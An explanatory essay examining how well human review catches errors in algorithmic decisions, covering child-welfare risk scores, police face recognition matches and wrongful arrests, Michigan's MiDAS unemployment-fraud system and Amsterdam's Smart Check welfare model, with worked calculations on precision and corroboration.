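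Rittenhouse and colleagues found that false positives and false negatives both fell for black and white children after Allegheny County introduced the tool. They defined errors by whether children were later removed from their homes, so the result shows that screening came closer to the agency's own later decisions. The result is more informative because investigators didn't see the scores, but it doesn't measure abuse that the agency never discovered. Two of the three authors also helped to develop the tool.

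Even a perfect prediction of harm wouldn't be enough to decide which family to visit, because visits reduce the risk more for some children than for others. Suppose one child has a 40% risk of serious harm, and a caseworker is already involved, so another visit would lower the risk only to 38%. A second child has a 10% risk, which a visit would lower to 4%. Ranking by risk would give the first child priority, but visiting the second would prevent three times as much harm. Grimon and Mills think the workers in their study may have been making judgements of this kind.

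A worker who rejects a high score may therefore be pursuing a different aim rather than making an error. But that explanation could excuse any decision unless someone tests it against an outcome that neither the worker nor the tool controls. Injuries treated in hospital are a better test than removals, though some injuries are accidental and some parents avoid hospitals. Grimon and Mills found no significant fall in hospital visits overall, which makes it less likely that families had stopped seeking care.

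Other agencies have tried to predict serious harm itself. Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing* reports that New York City's main algorithm uses 279 variables and was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. The city says it uses its algorithms only to choose which cases staff should review. Past contact with the agency raises a family's score even if the agency found no abuse, so predicting serious harm doesn't remove the problem of unequal reporting.

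Severe harm is also rare, which makes false positives hard to avoid. Project Milk Carton's *The Number that Knocks* (2026), from a newsletter critical of these tools, cites press reports that an Illinois system gave more than 4,100 children at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury, yet failed to flag children who died. Illinois shut it down in 2017. A Los Angeles pilot correctly identified 171 cases and produced 3,829 false positives, a precision of about 4%. The county abandoned it because staff couldn't have handled so many alerts. In late 2024, the county decided to adopt a separate model permanently after reporting improvements in child safety.

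In July 2026, *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an earlier article in the same newsletter series, reported that a federal disability-discrimination inquiry into the Pittsburgh-area tool had been open since 2022 without public findings. Meanwhile, the federal government was offering child welfare agencies $6 million to pilot predictive tools, including some for hotline calls, and expected to make the first awards around 30 September.

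## Face recognition matches checked by people

A person checking a face recognition match often has only the two photographs that the software has already compared, whereas the social workers who screened hotline calls had heard an allegation that the risk score left out. People also find strangers' faces harder to match than familiar ones, and the faces in police matches are usually those of strangers.

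### Photo searches and live alerts

Photo search is one of the two main ways police use face recognition. Investigators use it to identify an unknown suspect from a picture, perhaps from a shop's camera. The UK government's guide *Police use of facial recognition* explains that a trained operator compares the picture with custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software then lists the most similar faces. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that the database holds over 16.5 million facial records and that police ran 252,798 photo searches in 2024.

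With live alerts, cameras in the street compare every passer-by with a watchlist. London's list has about 17,000 people, with images mostly from custody photographs, according to The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*. When a passer-by looks similar enough to someone on the list, nearby officers get an alert, compare the two images and decide whether to stop the person.

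In both cases the software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and counts the pair as a match if the score is above a threshold. The false match rate is the share of pairs showing two different people that score above the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but usually leads to more missed matches.

The false match rate applies to each comparison, so a tiny rate can still produce many errors. At a rate of one in a million, a search of 16.5 million photographs would return about 16 wrong faces, whether or not the suspect was in the database. If three million people walked past a camera linked to a watchlist of 17,000, the software would make 51 billion comparisons. The same rate would then produce 51,000 false alerts, so live systems need much stricter thresholds.

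### What untrained reviewers catch

In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, published in October 2026, Edakoth and colleagues tested how well people spot false matches made by face recognition software. They used four commercial algorithms and good-quality photographs of 2,087 people, who form about 2.2 million possible pairs. An algorithm would wrongly match about 2,200 of those pairs at a threshold with a false match rate of one in 1,000, and about two at a rate of one in a million.

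The researchers defined three security levels. At the lowest level, between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 pairs of different people score as high as the false matches did. At the highest level, between one in a million and one in 100,000 do. For each algorithm and level, the researchers took the three false matches with the highest scores, which were probably the hardest to spot. They also took the three true matches with the lowest scores.

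The reviewers were 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each rated twelve pairs from one algorithm, nine of them false matches, on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same. A rating of "not sure" counted as rejecting the match. The volunteers had no time limit and didn't see the algorithm's scores or decisions.

Reviewers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the least strict setting and 21% at the strictest, so the rate of this error more than doubled. Their detection of false matches fell from 91.5% to 79%, not by more than half as the paper's discussion says. They recognised only 67% of the true matches.

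The choice of algorithm also affected how many false matches reviewers accepted, although all four algorithms missed no more than 1% of true matches at these settings. The published measures imply that reviewers at the highest level accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from another and 29% from the last. An agency that compared only the algorithms' accuracy without reviewers would miss this difference.

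Edakoth and colleagues warn that stricter settings make human oversight less effective. This is true for each match, but it could mislead an agency choosing a threshold, because a stricter setting can still leave far fewer errors after review. Suppose the software makes ten million comparisons between different people. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, it produces 10,000 false matches, and reviewers with these error rates would accept nearly 900 of them. At one in 100,000, it produces 100 false matches, and reviewers would accept perhaps 20 to 30.

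### Reviewing good matches and bad ones

At the highest security level, reviewers kept 67% of true matches (t = 0.67) and 21% of false ones (f = 0.21). By the break-even rule, review at these rates increases the number of correct decisions only if fewer than about 70% of the software's matches are correct. The table shows how review would change the results for 100 matches if 50% of them were correct and if 90% were.

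| | 50% of matches right | 90% of matches right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions without review | 50 | 90 |
| False matches the reviewer removes | 39.5 | 7.9 |
| True matches the reviewer discards | 16.5 | 29.7 |
| Correct decisions with review | 73 | 68.2 |
| Precision after review | 76% | 97% |

In the second case, review raises precision from 90% to 97% but more than triples the number of errors. If the next step is an arrest, the reviewer prevents about eight wrongful arrests but also about 30 correct ones, so review is still worth having if a wrongful arrest is at least 3.8 times as bad as failing to act on a true match.

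The main problem is that the reviewers rejected a third of the true matches. Better detection of false matches would hardly change the break-even point. It rises from about 70% to 73% at the lowest security level, where reviewers accepted only 8.5% of false matches, and stays between 69% and 72% across the four algorithms at the highest level.

That is probably worse than reviewers would do with ordinary true matches, since the researchers picked those with the lowest scores. Seeing nine false matches among twelve pairs may also have made the volunteers more likely to answer "different". If reviewers recognised 90% of true matches and still accepted 21% of false ones, the break-even point would be about 89%. But the photographs were much better than most police images, with even lighting and each person facing the camera. Police databases are also far larger, so they can contain closer lookalikes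 than the researchers could find among 2,087 people.

### Examiners, passport officers and the software's answer

Specialist facial examiners learn to compare features one at a time instead of relying on an overall impression. Edakoth and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues in which trained examiners and "super-recognisers", people with unusual natural ability, matched strangers' faces more accurately than others. Other research they cite found that the benefit of training depends on the method, and that novices improve if told to concentrate on particular facial features. Many agencies use staff with no formal training, or don't give their staff time for a full comparison.

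Practice alone may not help much. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists of candidates produced by a system that screens passport applications for fraud. On lists for adult faces, people made errors more than half the time. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better than students, while specialist examiners did about 20 percentage points better. A list is a harder test than a single pair because the software fills it with lookalikes, and the right person may not be among them.

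Reviewers in these jobs also know what the software has decided. In a 2020 experiment by Howard, Rabbitt and colleagues, volunteers who saw an earlier decision about a pair of faces moved their own ratings towards it. The earlier decision changed how much similarity they required before saying "same", but they were no worse at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones.

A shift like that would make the reviewer accept more true matches and more false ones. If it led the volunteers in the October 2026 study to accept 90% of true matches at the highest security level, and their ability to tell the pairs apart stayed the same, they would also accept about 52% of false matches. Correct decisions would fall from 73 to 69 in the first column of the table and rise from 68 to 86 in the second, where the software is usually right.

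When reviewers see only pairs that the software has matched, they already know its decision, so hiding it is difficult. An agency could mix in pairs that the software had rejected. It could also have a person and the software judge every pair separately and then combine their answers. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which combining independent judgements improved accuracy, but this approach requires a person to look at far more pairs.

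### Live alerts in Britain

London's Metropolitan Police reports a much higher success rate than any of the examples above. According to POST, 2,067 of the force's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were true, a precision of 99.5%, and they led to 962 arrests. The false alert rate was 0.0003% of the faces scanned. If the watchlist had about 17,000 people on it throughout, that is roughly one false match in five billion comparisons. This is a far stricter setting than any in the laboratory study.

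At that precision, a reviewer who caught all ten false alerts would still add more errors than they removed if they dismissed eleven true ones. The laboratory volunteers rejected 33% of true matches, and at that rate would have dismissed about 680 true alerts.

London's officers can do better because they can talk to the person and get information the software never had, such as a name or an identity document. The Straits Times describes officers who approached a man after an alert, questioned him briefly and let him go. The police later said that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions rather than an arrest warrant.

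Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* gives a slightly different count of eight false identifications, four of which led police to check the person. So the comparison of images seems to have stopped about half of the errors, though eight cases are too few to give a reliable rate. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's live face recognition work, says that no false alert has ever led to an arrest. If so, officers caught the other errors after stopping people.

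Police may still stop an innocent person in the street after a false alert. The Met's system wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife campaigner. He and the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the system's use in court (Computer Weekly, *Met claims success for permanent facial recognition in Croydon*). They lost in April 2026.

The success rate also depends on where the cameras are. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The system produced one alert, which was false. At the Met's false alert rate, 500,000 faces would produce one or two false alerts, so the railway system may have been no worse than the Met's at telling faces apart. The trial produced no true alerts, either because few wanted people passed the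 cameras or because the system missed them.

Live use of face recognition has grown, according to more recent police figures. Arab48's *تقنية التعرف إلى الوجوه توسّع حضورها في شوارع لندن* (2026) reported that the Met's cameras produced 214 alerts at the Notting Hill Carnival in August 2026 and contributed to 121 arrests, up from 61 the year before. Alerts without arrests aren't necessarily mistakes. The police also identified 86 registered sex offenders to check whether they were obeying their restrictions, and arrested only seven.

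These figures all leave out wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert. An audit also suggests that the police don't manage the human check carefully. The UK's data protection regulator found that the Met wasn't refreshing officers' training on live alerts or officially recording who had completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*.

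### British photo searches

No comparable success rate exists for photo searches, although British police now run more than 300,000 a year. In November 2026, the policing inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, reported that forces often lacked the records to judge how well the searches worked. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* summarises the findings. Inspectors found that investigators didn't always look for other evidence before acting on a match. A match doesn't meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers thought it did or were unsure.

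Much of the training goes to the operators who run the searches, but investigators decide what to do with the results. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* says that some less experienced investigators didn't always understand that they had to corroborate a potential match. The inspection report, quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, describes a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology, leading to "inappropriate investigative action".

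The police had recently made this human check more important by lowering the threshold for a match. In 2024, the National Physical Laboratory found that at the threshold then in use, the national database's algorithm produced more false matches for some demographic groups. The police raised the threshold, which reduced both false and successful matches, then lowered it in November 2024 after officers reported how the change affected their work.

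That was sensible only if reviewers removed enough of the extra false matches, and the forces couldn't tell whether they did. National rules require them to audit 1% of their search records. LBC reports that only two forces audited the required number and ten audited more, while 22 sent in incomplete returns or none. Seven had no auditor, and two had auditors who couldn't access the database.

Big Brother Watch gives two British examples of wrongful arrest. Police held Alvi Choudhury for nine hours, and a roofer from Harlesden ended up in court. The inspectorate couldn't establish whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest.

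### Americans arrested after a false match

Police reliance on false face recognition results had led to at least 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States by June 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. This count can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many searches police ran or how many false matches they quietly dropped. The cases do show how people checked the matches when those checks failed, though much of the detail comes from the victims' lawsuits, and courts haven't yet tested most of it.

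Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) describes the case of Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles from the McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, where a man tried to lure a child in November 2023. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a screen, and police ran a face search on the blurred, partly shadowed photo. A police report recorded a 93% match with Dillon. Police arrested him in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charge after his lawyer showed that he had been at work on the day of the incident.

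The 93% is a similarity score, so it can't show the chance that Dillon was the right man. If the culprit isn't in the database, the best match is the wrong person, however high the score. Florida's system has held tens of millions of photographs, and among that many, an innocent person could easily resemble a blurred picture.

A witness also picked Dillon out of a photo line-up, which looked like a second piece of evidence. Global News' *Florida man sues police over false arrest linked to facial recognition error* explains the lawsuit's objection. The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the picture. The other people in a line-up should also look roughly like the culprit, but they aren't found by searching millions of photographs for a resemblance. An innocent man chosen by face recognition is therefore likely to resemble the culprit most, and a witness trying to help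 may well choose him.

The police had better ways to check. The suspect had collected an order placed in advance, so there was probably an online account with a name and a payment card. The restaurant's manager recognised him as a regular customer. According to the lawsuit, police never asked for the order records or looked for footage of earlier visits. The officer did search the licence-plate cameras, which had not recorded Dillon's vehicles in Jacksonville Beach around the time of the crime. The lawsuit also accuses him of leaving important evidence in Dillon's favour out of his arrest warrant application. Without that evidence, a judge could not have found the mistake, however carefully they read the application.

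In other cases, the victims say police hardly checked the match. Police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank thefts in North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away. She alleges in a complaint, described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, that the detective obtained a warrant without corroborating the match. No witness from the banks had identified her, and no record or transaction placed her in North Dakota. She says she spent six months in jail, while Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* gives five months and a release date of 24 December.

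Alain Vizcay Osorio makes a similar accusation against a detective in Florence, Kentucky, who investigated him for cheque fraud. Police arrested him in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when somebody presented the cheque.

Harvey Murphy's case, like Dillon's, involved a witness. *Suspecting with Data* (Fan, 2025) recounts from Murphy's lawsuit that a retail company told Houston police its own face recognition software had identified him as an armed robber. The company's staff then prepared the shop manager, who identified Murphy when police showed the manager his photograph. Murphy was in California at the time of the robbery. He says three inmates beat and sexually assaulted him in jail before his lawyer got him out.

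### Why a second look isn't fresh evidence

Police can easily mistake a repeated comparison for corroboration. Fan gives the example of *People v. Reyes*, a New York case about parcels stolen from a mail room. A face search returned one name, Reyes. Police rules didn't allow an arrest on the match alone, so the detective looked at the surveillance footage again, compared it with Reyes's mugshot and tattoos, and said he recognised Reyes. The arresting officers did much the same with stills from the footage.

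Fan calls this a farcical way round the rule, because the match had already led the detectives to expect to see Reyes. She is right about the faces. But face recognition software may ignore tattoos, so if a distinctive one was visible in the footage, comparing it with Reyes's arm would have added information. None of this settles whether Reyes was guilty, since a poor check can still confirm the right man.

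The value of a check depends on how much more often the reviewer accepts a true match than a false one. With the laboratory rates at the highest security level, a reviewer's acceptance multiplies the odds that a match is right by 0.67/0.21, or about 3.2, which raises a 50% chance of being right to 76%. A second reviewer looking at the same photographs would add less than the first, because two faces similar enough to fool one person will often fool another.

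Suppose the police check phone records instead. In this made-up example, the records would show a culprit's phone near the scene 80% of the time, but would show the phone of an innocent person from the other end of the state there only once in 1,000 cases. Finding the phone near the scene would multiply the odds that the man is the culprit by 800, raising an even chance to 99.9%. Finding it elsewhere would lower an even chance to about 17%. This works because looking like the culprit doesn't make an innocent man's phone more likely to be near the crime.

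Fresh evidence doesn't have to be that strong. Fan discusses *United States v. Rickmon*, in which police in Peoria, Illinois, stopped a car after microphones detected gunfire. The appeals court doubted that one such alert alone would justify a stop. It upheld this stop partly because several people had called 911 about shots and fleeing suspects, and the car was the only one on the only street leading away from the scene. The callers' reports didn't depend on the microphones, so they could have exposed a false alert.

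### Rules that require corroboration

Several American police departments say that a match is only a lead. New York's policy states that a match alone can't justify an arrest or a search warrant, and tells investigators to develop corroborating information. This differs from human review as European law usually describes it. The AI Act, for example, requires two people to confirm some matches, but two competent people can do this by looking at the same pair of photographs, without any other evidence.

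Fan argues that department policies aren't enough, because officers can ignore them. The training manual in Hennepin County, Minnesota, required independent verification of face matches, but detectives there still wrongly identified Kylese Perryman as a violent robber, and police arrested him. When he sued, the rule helped the county get his claim against it dismissed. Under American civil rights law, a local government is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, and the detectives had broken the county's policy.

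Qualified immunity often protects the officers themselves. It shields officials from being sued unless they violated a clearly established right, and breaking a department's rule isn't enough to meet that standard. So Fan wants legislatures or courts to say that a face recognition match can't amount to probable cause without corroboration, and that evidence largely produced by the match doesn't count as corroboration.

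In November 2026, S. Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit, as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and he denied the detective qualified immunity at this stage. This is an early decision by one trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it. Still, it gives officers a personal reason to look for more evidence, something the policies in Hennepin County and Florence evidently didn't do.

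A corroboration rule can also stop police from arresting the right person. Suppose investigators can find fresh evidence against 80% of the people the software matched correctly, and mistakenly find it against 2% of those it matched wrongly. If half of 100 matches are right, the rule allows 40 right arrests and one wrong one. Police also drop 49 false matches, so they make 89 correct decisions, compared with 73 when a laboratory reviewer looks at the photographs. If 90 of the 100 matches are right, police would make 90 correct decisions by arresting everyone matched, but only about 82 under the rule. The rule prevents nearly all of the ten wrong arrests but holds up 18 right ones.

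Those 18 aren't necessarily lost. An investigator who hasn't found corroboration yet can keep looking, whereas a reviewer who decides that two photographs show different people may end the inquiry. A delay of a few weeks in a suspected cheque fraud case will usually do much less harm than jailing the wrong man. Delay is more dangerous when an armed robber may strike again, and police would then have a stronger reason to assign more people to look for other evidence.

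## Welfare-fraud flags in Michigan and Amsterdam

A corroboration rule requires police to look for fresh evidence before they act on a match. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency instead left it to the people it accused to provide evidence. When its software flagged someone for suspected fraud, that person had ten days to answer a questionnaire, and the software counted a failure to reply as guilt. The state later reviewed more than 60,000 of the resulting penalties. An investigator had handled some of them and no human had looked at the rest, so the review gives error rates for the same system with and without human involvement.

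Amsterdam was far more careful than Michigan. The city spent years building a welfare-fraud model that its staff could read and that was meant to treat different groups equally. It tried the model on real applications in 2023 and then dropped it.

### Ten days to answer

Michigan used software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). According to Michigan Public (2015), it compared what claimants had told the agency with what their employers had reported, and flagged any mismatch. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire. According to a federal appeals court opinion published by FindLaw, MiDAS next applied logic trees, which are chains of if-then rules. These rules led to a finding of fraud if the claimant didn't return the questionnaire or picked certain multiple-choice answers.

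A mismatch often had an innocent cause. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for six weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Her employer reports $6,000 for the quarter. If the agency spreads that evenly over thirteen weeks, she seems to have earned about $460 in each week she claimed benefits, even though she truthfully reported earning nothing.

Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin who had the opposite problem. Her part-time job paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer reported what she had actually earned each week. MiDAS found fraud without any human review, and she needed a year and a half to clear her name. She didn't learn what the discrepancy was until the end, although she could probably have explained it quickly.

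The penalty was up to four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest, including the repayment. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) notes that the state could start taking wages and tax refunds without first holding a hearing. In *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, an early opinion in a lawsuit over the system, the claimant Michelle Davison said she learned of the accusation only when the federal tax authority wrote that her refund was gone.

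The agency established more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times its yearly average. This might have looked like a great success to an agency that counted only fraud findings.

### The same system with and without investigators

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results for all 62,784 unappealed penalties from the period.

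| | Computer alone | Referred to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud penalties reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share reversed | 85% | 44% |
| Reversed (approx.) | 34,170 | 9,940 |
| Upheld (approx.) | 6,030 | 12,650 |

If the later reviewers were right, 85% of the penalties were wrong when the computer acted alone, and 44% were wrong when an investigator had been involved. A better-known error rate, 93%, comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 fully automated cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that December. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) still uses the 93% figure, but the 85% figure covers nearly twice as many cases.

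The investigators probably account for only part of the difference between 15% and 56%, because the cases the software referred to them were probably stronger to begin with. The investigators upheld about 12,650 cases that survived the later review. If only 15% of the referred cases had been real fraud, as with the rest, they would have needed at least 84,000 referrals to find that many, even if they never cleared a guilty person. They would have cleared about 62,000 of those referrals. According to Michigan Public, the system flagged only 53,633 cases of fraud in the whole period, though that count may leave out cases that investigators cleared.

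The groups are also not clearly separated. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment insurance agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) put the number of cases with some staff involvement at roughly 28,000, but by August the figure was 22,589. The agency may have reclassified some cases or removed those that went to appeal.

So the figures can't be used to tell how much the investigators improved accuracy, because the choice of cases may also have affected the error rate. But even after an investigator had handled the case, 44% of the penalties were wrong.

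As with the airline passenger matches, precision was so low that even careless review would have reduced the number of mistakes. A reviewer who rejected every automated finding without reading it would have been right 85% of the time. That reviewer would also have cleared about 6,000 people who had committed fraud, but few people would consider that worse than imposing a fourfold penalty on innocent people.

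### Overpaid, but not dishonest

Whether the computer was wrong 85% of the time depends on whether it was supposed to detect fraud or any overpayment. The agency reported that in most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to commit fraud. If that is true of more than half of the 44,100 reversals, then at least 65% of all the penalties involved a real overpayment, although only 30% were still classed as fraud.

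MiDAS was mediocre at finding overpayments, but the serious harm came from treating them as fraud, which requires intent. A mismatch in wage records doesn't show whether the claimant lied, misread the form or divided a pay cheque by two.

These figures come from the agency itself, and parts of its account are hard to reconcile. In its May report, the agency attributed 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement to its averaging of quarterly wages, which sounds like a mistake about whether the claimant was overpaid at all. The two explanations may overlap, since a claimant whose wages the agency averaged could still have been somewhat overpaid.

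Neither report describes what the investigators could see or change, but the 72% is some evidence. They let thousands of penalties through on the basis of averaged wages, so either they couldn't get the weekly figures or they didn't ask for them. A second person looking at the same averages is in much the same position as the detective who looks again at the same two photographs.

### What silence proves

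Only the questionnaire in this process could have supplied the missing evidence about intent. Its weakness was the rule for people who didn't answer.

Silence is evidence of fraud only if guilty people are more likely to stay silent than innocent ones. As an invented example, suppose that 15% of the people sent the questionnaire had committed fraud, and that 80% of the guilty and 60% of the innocent failed to answer in time. Of every 100 people, 12 guilty and 51 innocent ones would stay silent, so a silent person would have a 19% chance of being guilty. Innocent people had good reasons not to answer. Government Technology reports that the system reopened cases going back as far as 2007. Someone who had claimed benefits that long ago might have moved, and would have had little reason to expect a letter.

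An investigator who opened such a file would have found a mismatch and a missing form. He could have sought real corroboration by phoning the claimant or the employer. But if he treated the missing form as the claimant's failure to prove her innocence, he had no reason to call, and his review would confirm the software's finding.

Appeals were supposed to be the remedy, and the agency acknowledged that people often present facts at a hearing that it hadn't had before. In the year to September 2016, administrative judges reversed or changed its decision in 41% of all the cases they heard, not just those about fraud. But only 4,955 of the fraud penalties from the MiDAS period, about 7%, were resolved on appeal. The other 93% stood unchallenged until the review, which reversed 70% of them, so the low number of appeals did not mean that the findings were sound.

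In 2024, the state settled a class action covering about 3,000 people for $20 million. It had already changed the law to forbid fraud findings that no human has verified, according to a 2017 news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. That requirement would have kept the 40,195 fully automated penalties from going out unverified, but it might not have stopped the other 22,589, because an investigator had already been involved in those.

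### Fifteen facts about an applicant

Amsterdam had reason to be careful because Dutch officials, with the help of an algorithm, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud. The scandal brought down the national government in 2021.

In Amsterdam's ordinary process, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or turn up at their home. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, republished by the Pulitzer Center, cites city figures showing that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted a model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening, send fewer people to investigators and select them more accurately.

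Amsterdam chose an Explainable Boosting Machine, the kind of model that came within eight pairs in a thousand of an opaque one in Kentucky. The model combined 15 facts about each applicant, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file, into a risk score and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. Some of these choices followed objections from a council of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council eventually asked the city to abandon the experiment. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everybody through an algorithm was disproportionate.

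In Amsterdam, a flag had much milder consequences than in Michigan. Under the procedure described in *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third employee made the decision. Staff who handled unflagged applications could still refer them to the investigators, which gave the city a way to catch some false negatives. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much. At every stage, the city had to find something wrong before it could refuse an applicant, and applicants didn't have to disprove a score.

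### Learning from people already under suspicion

Amsterdam trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that the city admitted its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so the model was partly learning what past officials had considered worth investigating.

The other is that people the city has already investigated aren't typical applicants. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the population the model would screen.

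Lighthouse's figures for the first version of the model make it possible to see how much this could matter.

| First model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

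Flags on Dutch applicants were right about 60% of the time. The same figures imply that 47% of the Dutch people in this data deserved investigation, so flagging improved on picking names at random by only 13 percentage points. It caught about 44% of the cases that deserved investigation.

If the model had those error rates among 1,000 ordinary Dutch applicants, 70 of whom deserved investigation, it would correctly flag 31 and wrongly flag about 240, a precision of 11%. The real result was probably better, because most ordinary applicants look less suspicious than people already chosen for investigation. Still, a model trained and tuned on people half of whom deserved investigation is likely to flag too many when applied to ordinary applicants.

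### Fair by one measure

The table also shows why the city had to choose a definition of fairness. Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged, but each flag on a non-Dutch applicant was more likely to be right. This is possible because a larger share of the non-Dutch group had problems in their applications, at least according to the labels. When groups differ in this way, no imperfect model can make all these measures equal.

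The city chose the measure in the second row, the share of all members of a group who are wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the first model was biased. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Caseworkers instead tended to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals more often.

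The city corrected the model by changing the weight of each training case. Among people who had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western nationalities. Among people who hadn't, it did the reverse. This weakened the link that the retrained model could learn between deserving investigation and characteristics associated with a foreign nationality. The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western nationals almost disappeared.

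Full-time parents were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. The city hadn't looked at parents in its own bias tests. But in its internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a live trial.

### The pilot

Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 applications through Smart Check in the spring and summer of 2023. The model flagged more people than the city had intended, and it was no better than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed investigating. Its bias had also reversed, and it was now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. In November 2023, the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the project. It had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte.

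Neither Lighthouse Reports nor the Pulitzer Center article gives the number of applications the model flagged in the pilot or the number of investigations that found a problem. They also differ on how the model was compared with caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the usual screening, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse is right, the caseworkers' results must come from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

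Lighthouse wrote that investigations went up while "the likelihood to find investigation worthy applications barely changed". This could mean that the share of investigations that found a problem (the precision) stayed about the same, or that the number of problems found did. Suppose caseworkers would have sent 112 of the 1,600 applications to investigators, who would have found problems in 50, and that the model sent 200. If precision stayed at 45%, investigators found problems in about 89 of the model's 200, and a higher threshold for flagging would probably have made the model more precise than the caseworkers. If the number of problems found stayed at 50, precision fell from 45% to 25%, and the model may have been worse than the caseworkers at ranking applicants.

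Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low and could easily have been raised. A higher threshold would have prevented the excess flags, but whether the model would then have been worth using depends on which of these two readings is correct.

The renewed bias may also be less certain than it sounds. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, but if the model had wrongly flagged 100 of 800 men and 122 of 800 women, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in nine. The project's manager wanted another year of testing, partly because the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. A longer trial might have shown whether the bias was real, but more actual applicants would have faced needless investigations.

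### Whether readability was to blame

According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Amsterdam deliberately chose an explainable algorithm over more opaque ones. A proper test of whether this choice reduced accuracy would train an opaque model on the same 3,400 cases and run it on the same live applications. The published accounts include no such result.

The known faults don't seem to come from the model's readability, though. An opaque model would have learned from the same unusual population and subjective labels. It would also have needed a threshold, which someone could just as easily have set too low. With only 3,400 cases and 15 facts, it would have had little extra detail to use. Leaving out age and reweighting the data may well have reduced accuracy somewhat, but the city did both for fairness and could have done so with any model.

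The city learned that the model flagged too many people in 2023, and that its bias had reversed, by investigating the people flagged and counting the mistakes in each group. Nobody could have learned this from the model's charts, and the same check works equally well for a model nobody can read. Readability played a smaller part in exposing the weakness. Knowing the 15 facts let benefit recipients object to particular ones, and access to the model let reporters invent an applicant and see how the applicant would score. An explanation is of little use without a count of mistakes, as the register entry shows. Its latest revision, from September 2025, marks the model as out of use but keeps the city's earlier statement that the model can judge applications better than a staff member.

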